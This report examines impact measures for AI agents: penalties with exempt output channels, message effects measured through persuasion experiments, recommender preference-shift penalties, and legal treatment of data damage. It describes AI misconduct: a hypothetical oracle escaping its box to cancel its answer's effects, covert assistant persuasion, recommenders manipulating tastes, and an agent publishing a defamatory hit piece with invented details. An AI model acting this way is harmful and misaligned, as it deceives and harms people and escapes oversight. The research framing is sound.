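The score still does not reflect what the secret is worth. A key to an empty test server scores 128 bits, the same as a key to the payroll. Revealing whether a named employee has a certain illness scores at most one bit, because the answer is yes or no, but it may do far more harm than losing control of the test server.

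The other three actions all score zero because they destroy things without revealing anything. Critch's measure of infiltration does not distinguish them either if the agents use only the access they were given. If an intruder broke in to do the same damage, overwriting the customer table could count as up to 80 million bits of infiltration, and turning off the cold store as at most one bit.

The rule about untrusted text could stop an agent from obeying a stranger's email that tells it to turn off the cold store. But the rule depends only on where the instruction came from, so it would also stop the agent from acting on a stranger's correct warning that the cooling had failed and needed switching back on. If the agent turned the store off through its own mistake, the rule would not block the command.

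In the discussion of boundaries, a commenter asked whether destroying all of a person's food sources, without touching the person, would pierce their boundary. davidad answered "almost surely not", and said a safe AI would therefore also need a few positive goals, such as providing food and clean water.

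## Counting the effects of messages on people

An AI that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. It doesn't break anything or edit records, and it may not reveal any secrets. Boundary measures mostly miss its effects on readers, because lies reach them through the same approved channel as true answers.

Suppose a hospital asks such an AI which of two drugs to give a patient. If the impact measure R counts everything that follows from the answer, the pharmacy's order and the patient's recovery both add to the penalty, so a more useful answer gets a larger penalty. If R ignores answers, the penalty is zero whether the AI names the right drug or a lethal one.

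Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that there is always a weight μ that permits useful answers and still prevents dangerous ones. The fact that the AI did anything at all might make the news and affect economic policy or the future of AI. If the AI can foresee this, every answer has a large impact. Lowering μ gradually is also risky, because the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and then become dangerous at the next one, without ever being safely useful in between.

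### Exempting the answer

The simplest way out is to exempt the output channel, the route by which an AI delivers the answer or message it was asked for. If O is the message, Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty becomes

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

As before, V stands for the values on the designers' list, X means the AI is on, and ¬X means it is off. Both probabilities now assume that the same message came out. To make that possible when the AI is off, a backup device prints a random message, which has a tiny chance of matching the AI's. The AI also sits in a sealed box so people can't see whether it is running.

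Suppose a company asks whether to replace its cold store's compressor, and the AI answers "replace it". The chance of a new compressor by Friday is 95% with the AI on and 5% with it off, so without the exemption R is at least 0.9. With the exemption, the staff read "replace it" whether the AI is on or off, so the chance is 95% either way and the purchase adds nothing to R. If the AI also copies itself onto another company's server, R is high because the copy exists only if the AI is on.

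This confines the risk to the AI's message by blocking its other routes of influence, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message can still be very dangerous. If the AI answers "turn the store off" and the staff obey, the food spoils in both worlds and R is zero.

Their alternative is to assume a later announcement of success, A, instead of the message. For example, suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. The owners later announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others, which a random pick would do one time in a thousand. R then compares the world where the AI's tip succeeded with the world where a random tip did. The owners profit in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalised for their profit. But if the AI's message also contained a rumour that ruined the other 999 companies, the rumour would count.

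This protects people only if success without the AI is reasonably likely. A random device would pick the best of a thousand stocks five times in a row only once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A world where that happened would be so strange that making the real world resemble it would do little to guarantee people's safety. The announcement is also suitable only for the comparison, because an AI with the goal of bringing it about might trick the owners into making it.

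Some tasks, such as aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, are very unlikely to succeed by luck. For these, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest splitting the message between two AIs, with one giving the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI is designed to consider only worlds where the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so each AI can give its coordinate while predicting little impact. When both are on, the two coordinates let the laser deflect the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can detect that the other is on.

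### The oracle and the hurricane

Without an exemption for messages, an AI may try to cancel the effects of its own answer. The forum discussion of Armstrong's earlier proposal included an extreme example. Someone asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whether a certain computer program ever halts. The oracle answers "YES", and seeing the word makes the reader sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle foresees this, so to cancel the effect it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

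An AI is unlikely to predict a hurricane from a sneeze, but people's reactions can be much easier to predict than the weather. In one example, an oracle AI's answer leads a researcher to break up with their partner, and the oracle then goes to enormous lengths to reunite the couple. The oracle is offsetting, like the agent that puts a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt. Refusing to answer might not help either, because the researchers could infer from the refusal that the question was important.

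The exemption removes this incentive. If both worlds contain the word "YES", neither has the hurricane, and the oracle has nothing to cancel. But the oracle would also get no penalty if the same word caused a hurricane.

Another suggestion was to count only what happens outside the box in the next hour. After 30 minutes the operators would destroy everything in the box except the stored answer, which they would read once the hour was over. All the answer's effects on people would then fall outside the period R covers. A critic asked whether this was any different from giving the AI goals that end in an hour, limiting the length of its answer, and blowing up the computer. The idea's defender conceded that the AI could still choose a malicious answer.

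### Measuring a change of mind

To count a message's effects, a designer has to find out what people think and do because of it. The designer can ask for their opinions before and after the message to compare them with the starting state, and can use a control group that gets a different message to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose people's support for closing a road to cars rises from 40 to 55 out of 100 after they talk to a chatbot, while support in a control group that talked about gardening rises from 40 to 43. The chatbot's effect is 12 points. The designer can then track later behaviour to see whether the change in opinion had any consequences.

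*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used all three. In the opinion experiments, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes in a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Change in opinion relative to the control group |
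|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

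In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of this was temporary. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, there was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision. Measuring only opinions ten months later would miss most of what happened, including consequences that outlast the change in opinion. The charity keeps the money, and a vote cast the day after a conversation still counts if the voter later returns to their old opinion.

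### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss a particular topic. By contrast, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited registered American voters to use a general-purpose assistant. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

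Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The uncertainty range for the 1-point shift is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero.

The covert group had 92,308 sessions with the assistant, but basic income came up in only about 3.4% of its conversations. Four in ten users never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest but were no more persuaded, so rarity only partly explains the covert group's result. The mentions were also brief, with the sentences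 that named basic income totaling about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The number of messages does not measure their effect. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, or 80 over the eight weeks. A count of conversations would score the covert assistant 80 times as high as the single open conversation, even though the open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far. That difference in effect might narrow with time, since Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If it faded as much as the opinion changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after ten months.

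Counting factual claims predicts persuasion better than counting messages. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. But these conversations were all about a chosen policy, so a high number of claims about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would not indicate a change in anyone's vote. Persuasiveness also varies by model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

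An impact measure also has to account for how many people a message reaches. An assistant that shifts ten million voters by 1 point changes 100,000 votes, while one that shifts a thousand voters by 21 points changes 210. But given the uncertainty in the covert experiment, the first figure could be anywhere from 160,000 votes in the opposite direction to 370,000 in the intended one. When an agent emails a single manager, there is no control group, so its designer can only predict the effect from how other people responded to similar messages.

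### Penalising changes in what people want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, can make such predictions from millions of past choices. A system that maximises engagement over months has an incentive to change its users, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed estimating these changes before releasing a system, and training it to avoid any not identified as safe.

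Their method starts with records of what a system offered and what people chose. From these, a neural network learns to infer each person's preferences and predict how they would change under a different recommender. The designer then compares the predicted preferences with "safe" ones:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item a person chooses at step t, uₜ is their preferences at that step, and sₜ is the safe preferences. The product xₜ·uₜ is how much someone with preferences uₜ values the item. If a person picks ten angry political videos, each worth 8 points under their current preferences but 3 under the safe ones, D is 10 × (8 − 3) = 50.

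Choosing the safe preferences is the same problem as choosing a baseline. One option is the person's initial preferences, but preferences change anyway, and this option rewards a system for keeping them fixed. Another is how the person's preferences would have changed with random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural preference shifts". They used both, training a recommender to choose items that people would value under their current, initial and natural preferences.

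The table gives the results for simulated users. Each figure is the total value of the chosen items over a run, judged by one set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| The same, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drew users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. By the end, users were choosing things they would not have valued at all at the start. The penalty prevented most of this and reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalty still worked when the recommender trained on user behaviour predicted by the neural network, which had learned from past records. Limiting the recommender to looking one step ahead was not enough by itself, because it still pulled users away from their initial tastes,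 though less strongly.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward manipulation, which some real services may not do. Their method also needs a good model of how people choose, and it treats preferences as whatever explains someone's choices at the moment. That poorly describes a person who keeps watching videos they wish they could stop watching. The later experiment by Velez and colleagues had real users and a control group. It measured a shift in opinion but did not train the assistant to avoid causing one.

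### Manipulation and teaching

A penalty on changing people's minds also penalises teaching. If an AI explains to a patient that grapefruit is dangerous with their medicine, the patient may permanently change what they believe and what they eat. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will also penalise harmless changes, and want a large deviation from the safe preferences to prompt an investigation.

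The size of a change in opinion is a poor guide to whether manipulation caused it. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved opinion ten times as far as the covert assistant, so a penalty on opinion change would be ten times larger for the conversation. But many people would object more to the assistant, because it concealed what it was doing.

Asking people whether an AI agent misled them doesn't settle whether it did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly with the feeling of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied.

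A designer can check the claims separately, which would catch an AI that invents statistics but not one that mentions only the true facts on one side. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. Users with the covert assistant also rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

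To help separate teaching from manipulation, Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a person's preferences with those the person would develop if they could see and digest all the available material. A person with all the medical evidence would also avoid the grapefruit, so the warning would carry no penalty. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers used random recommendations as the baseline instead. This baseline penalizes good teaching. Someone who sees random videos will probably never learn Spanish, so a recommender that offers well-chosen lessons makes its user very different from the baseline.

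### An attack made of words

In February 2026 an AI agent did harm by publishing a blog post. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change, and Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) recounts that the agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The article presented invented details as fact. The agent also posted a link to it under the closed request, with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

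The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February. A follow-up on The Shamblog reports that the attack was 1,100 words long and appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which Shambaugh took as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, the operator called the project a "social experiment", denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and apologised.

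The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. That protects other people's files, but the attack needed only a public web page. Most of the earlier measures would detect almost nothing. A comparison of files would find a new blog post and a comment. The post revealed no secret key, and the agent could do much the same things afterwards. Exempting the blog as the agent's output channel would also have exempted the attack.

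The harm was in what readers might believe about Shambaugh and the hours Shambaugh spent writing a reply. Shambaugh also worried that an employer's AI might find the post while reviewing a job application and repeat its accusations. To measure the post's effect on readers' opinions, a researcher could show it to one group and not to another, then ask both whether they would hire Shambaugh. The same test would work with AI models that screen applicants.

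Shambaugh judged that the quick reply had worked, at least for now, so the actual damage may be small. The attempted damage was larger, and someone with less time or technical knowledge might not have managed such a reply. Some of the consequences are also hard to attribute. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the story with AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never said, then retracted it. The article would not have existed without the agent's post, so a comparison with inaction counts the false quotations as part of the agent's impact, though a designer might reasonably attribute them to the reporter.

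### Scoring the four test actions

In the table's example, the designer uses Armstrong and Levinstein's measure with the list entries suggested earlier for the four actions, and exempts everything the agent sends by email. The last column shows how much each action changes people's opinions.

| Test action | R with email exempt | Change in opinions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Broken vase | Close to 1 | None |
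| (b) Overwritten customer table | Close to 1 | None |
| (c) Leaked key | 0 | None |
| (d) Cold store | 0.98 | None |

The leaked key scores zero because R compares two worlds in which the outsider receives the same email. If the designer also exempted commands to equipment, the cold store would score zero too. For an agent that acts entirely through messages, a broad enough exemption would cover everything it does.

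Measuring opinion change misses all four actions. The outsider who receives the key learns something without necessarily changing their mind. The customers may be furious about the spoiled food, but the agent did not persuade them of anything. The measure is useful for cases like the attack on Shambaugh, alongside measures that cover data, secrets and equipment.

The exemption works better if it covers only answers sent to the person who requested them. A reply to the manager who asked about the compressor would be exempt. The email with the key would count, because the outsider had not asked the agent for anything. If an outsider did ask for the key, the designer would also need a rule about whose requests the agent may answer.

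## How law and incident rules treat damage to data

A company's auditor also has to apply legal rules about harm, whichever impact measure the company chooses. Some of these rules cover the deletion of a record only if it injures someone or damages something physical. Others cover the deletion itself, the financial loss it causes or the rights it infringes.

### Is data an object?

The most literal legal debate about damage to data is in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on civilian objects such as homes and schools. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, points out that no treaty in this area mentions data. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether "object" already includes it.

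Most of the experts on *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, thought data did not count as an object. As CCDCOE's *Military objectives* explains, they took an object to be "something visible and tangible", and data is neither. They were describing existing law, which they thought had not advanced far enough to include data. Their definition goes back to a 1987 treaty commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), when most civilian records were still on paper.

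In the 2015 article *Military Objectives 2.0*, Mačák argues that data is an object because people can alter and destroy it. This fits the purpose of the rule, which is to limit destruction. The treaty's French text, which has equal authority, also gives the argument some support because it uses the word *biens*, which in French law includes intangible property such as patents. But if anything that can be altered is an object, changing one word on a civilian web page might count as damaging a civilian object.

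The ICRC takes a narrower position. It lists the status of civilian data among the questions that still need clarifying, but it wants the law to protect *essential* civilian data, such as medical data, tax records, bank accounts and election lists. A paper tax file is certainly an object. If its digital replacement is not, a tax office that scans its records and shreds the paper loses legal protection for them.

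Biggio and Kastelic (2026) report in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* that 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, but only 11 had addressed whether data is an object. Seven of them, including France, Germany and Costa Rica, treat it as one. Israel and Denmark do not, and the other two want further study. Most of the world's states have not published a view on the question.

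The ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced new guidance from states in November, before a conference in Jordan in December. Guidance cannot amend a treaty, so the disagreement may well continue.

### What depends on the answer

If an army deletes civilian records, a lawyer has to ask both whether the records were an object and whether the deletion was an "attack", which the treaty defines as an act of violence. Biggio and Kastelic call a reading of this definition "restrictive" if it requires physical harm and excludes data, and "expansive" if it includes disabling equipment or deleting essential civilian data. Of the 24 states that mention the meaning of "attack", they classify six as restrictive and 12 as expansive. The other six do not elaborate or want more study.

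When an operation is an attack, the army may not aim it at civilian objects, may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Where these rules don't apply, the army still has a general duty to take care to spare civilians, and hospitals and some other services keep special protection. But CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* explains that ordinary civilian data has much more limited protection if it does not count as an object.

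Biggio and Kastelic consider an army that plans to release malware into a power grid's control system. The grid supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. In one version, the malware is expected to start fires in both. This is an attack under either reading. The army has to weigh the damage to the civilian building and its servers under the restrictive reading, and also the loss of the social security records under the expansive one.

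In the other version, the malware erases data without damaging any equipment. This is not an attack under the restrictive reading, but it is under the expansive one, which would make it unlawful if the malware spread through civilian and military data alike.

The restrictive reading can still cover data indirectly. Israel and Denmark accept that an operation against data may be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical objects. Israel gives the example of cutting the power at a military airfield when this is expected to crash an aircraft. An impact measure that ignores messages and counts only their physical results works the same way, and it also depends on forecasting those results.

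Costa Rica's position is that an operation counts as an attack if it stops equipment from providing its service, even temporarily and without physical damage. On that view, the cyberattack that cut off heating in Lviv would seem to qualify.

Counting data as an object also creates more military targets. Under the expansive reading, the army's simulation software can be a target in its own right, while under the restrictive reading only the computers, servers and building can be. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, an attacker must choose the one least dangerous to civilians. Under the expansive reading, the attacker might therefore have to erase the software instead of burning down the building.

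Neither reading covers leaks well, because copying data leaves it intact and armies may generally spy on civilians electronically. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a 2022 intrusion into the ICRC's own systems that exposed the names, locations and contact details of missing people, detainees and children separated from their families. Such a leak could put lives at risk without deleting anything. Separate rules protect humanitarian organisations and medical services, but not a company whose key leaks.

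### The EU AI Act

In peacetime, an auditor in Europe is more likely to need the AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- Someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
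- There is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", such as a power grid.
- The result is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which could include data protection law.
- There is "serious harm to property or the environment".

The word "indirectly" covers a chain of events like the one from a command to spoiled food. Harm to infrastructure or rights can count without physical damage. But harm to infrastructure must be "irreversible", which, taken literally, would exclude most blackouts because the power comes back. A death during a blackout would still count separately.

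DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, so an auditor can't tell from the definition alone whether a deleted database counts as harmed property. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on the definition in September 2025, but the draft does not cover the separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models. If an office agent runs on such a model, the model's provider may have to report an incident even when the agent is not a high-risk system.

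It is also unclear how much a provider has to report before the main duties for high-risk systems take effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026, but a week earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* adds that some providers must now report directly to the EU's AI Office.

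The amendment also narrows what counts as a "safety component", which is one route by which a system becomes high-risk. According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the system's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software meant only to improve performance or automate a process does not qualify. An agent that adjusts a cold store's cooling to save electricity would not be a safety component, even though a mistake could spoil all the food.

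### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets individuals claim compensation from the makers of defective products, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Besides death, injury and damage to property, it covers the "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products.

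Suppose a defect causes an AI agent that organises photographs to delete 20,000 of a family's pictures. If a recovery firm charges €600 to restore them, the family can claim that cost. If they can download the pictures again for free, they have no material loss to claim for. The number of deleted files does not in itself determine compensation, but a simple before-and-after comparison of the files would score both cases the same.

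According to the directive's introduction, the exclusion of professional data applies even if the owner also uses the data privately, so a self-employed plumber who keeps family and business contacts in one address book may have no claim. The introduction also distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data, and leaves leaks to data protection law. Purely economic losses, such as income lost while a service was down, do not by themselves create liability under the directive.

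### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 targets much larger losses. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), reports that the governor signed it on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents".

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. The model must play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in causing over $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier version that set the first threshold at 100 people and counted damage to "rights in money or property". The final law drops the reference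 to money but defines property as tangible or intangible. That definition could cover data, although a court might still have to decide whether a particular database is property.

Size alone is not enough. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
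- It evades the control of its developer or user.

If an agent under close supervision accidentally deletes a database worth $2 billion, the loss is large enough but the conduct probably doesn't qualify.

California's *SB 53* counts harm from a realized catastrophic risk as a critical safety incident. It also counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and loss of control over a model, but only if these lead to death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy the weights, perhaps the developer's most valuable data, without causing a reportable incident under the theft provision.

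Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. A false message can therefore be reportable even if nothing has been broken, stolen or deleted.

### Scoring the four test actions

The table assumes that each rule applies to the agent. For the law of armed conflict, it assumes that an army deliberately carried out each action against a civilian company. For the other rules, it assumes that the agent is a high-risk system, under the AI Act; that it is a defective product, under the directive; and that it runs on one of the most advanced models, under SB 53.

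| Test action | Attack on a civilian object? | Serious incident under the AI Act? | Compensation under the directive? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Broken vase | Yes | No, unless the vase is very valuable | Yes, if an individual owns it for private use | No |
| (b) Overwritten customer table | Only if data is an object | Possibly, through customers' data rights | No, the data is professional | No |
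| (c) Leaked key | No | Possibly, if it exposes personal data | No, nothing is destroyed | No |
| (d) Cold store | Yes, because food spoils | Probably, as harm to property | No, the food is business stock | No |

The directive is the only one of these laws that lists damage to data as a kind of harm, but the vase is the only loss here that it covers. The others are excluded because of who owns the property or data and what they use it for. Overwriting the 10,000 records could lead to compensation if they were one person's private letters.

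How the AI Act treats the damage to the customer table depends on what the records contain. EU data protection law treats both the accidental loss and the disclosure of personal data as breaches. Overwriting customers' addresses could therefore infringe their rights if the company had failed to protect the data properly. If the 10,000 records described machine parts, no one's data rights would be involved, and the auditor would have to ask whether the overwriting had seriously harmed the company's property.

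Under SB 53, the dollar amount of the damage matters most. The table of 10,000 records would pass the property threshold only if each record were worth more than $100,000. The cold store could pass the injury threshold if the spoiled food reached shops and seriously injured more than 50 people, but the agent's conduct would still have to be one of the kinds the law lists. The key could open something valuable enough to pass either threshold, but sending the key is not enough by itself.

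### A catastrophe made only of information

Suppose an AI agent erases a country's land register and every backup. Millions of people can no longer prove what they own, even though nobody is hurt and every house is still standing.

In wartime, the expansive reading would cover the erasure itself. The restrictive reading would cover it only if injury to people or damage to physical objects was foreseeable, for example from fights between rival owners.

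Under the AI Act, the loss of all the backups would be strong evidence of "irreversible" disruption if the register counted as critical infrastructure. Otherwise the auditor would have to show a serious loss of property or an infringement of people's rights.

The directive would not compensate for damage to the register, because the state uses it professionally. It also would not compensate a homeowner who could not sell a house, because that loss is purely economic. It would cover data loss only if the agent destroyed individuals' own private data and the loss cost them money.

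SB 53 would cover the erasure only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Lawyers could argue over whether losing only the proof of ownership counts as losing property. Even if it does, the agent must also have carried out a cyberattack, evaded control or done something else on the law's list.

The results change if the agent instead publishes every citizen's medical records and deletes nothing. The directive does not cover leaks, and SB 53 would cover this one only if it led to serious injuries or a huge loss of property. In wartime, special protection for medical services might apply, but treating data as an object would not by itself make the publication an attack. Under the AI Act, the infringement of patients' rights could be enough, even if nobody was injured and no property was lost.
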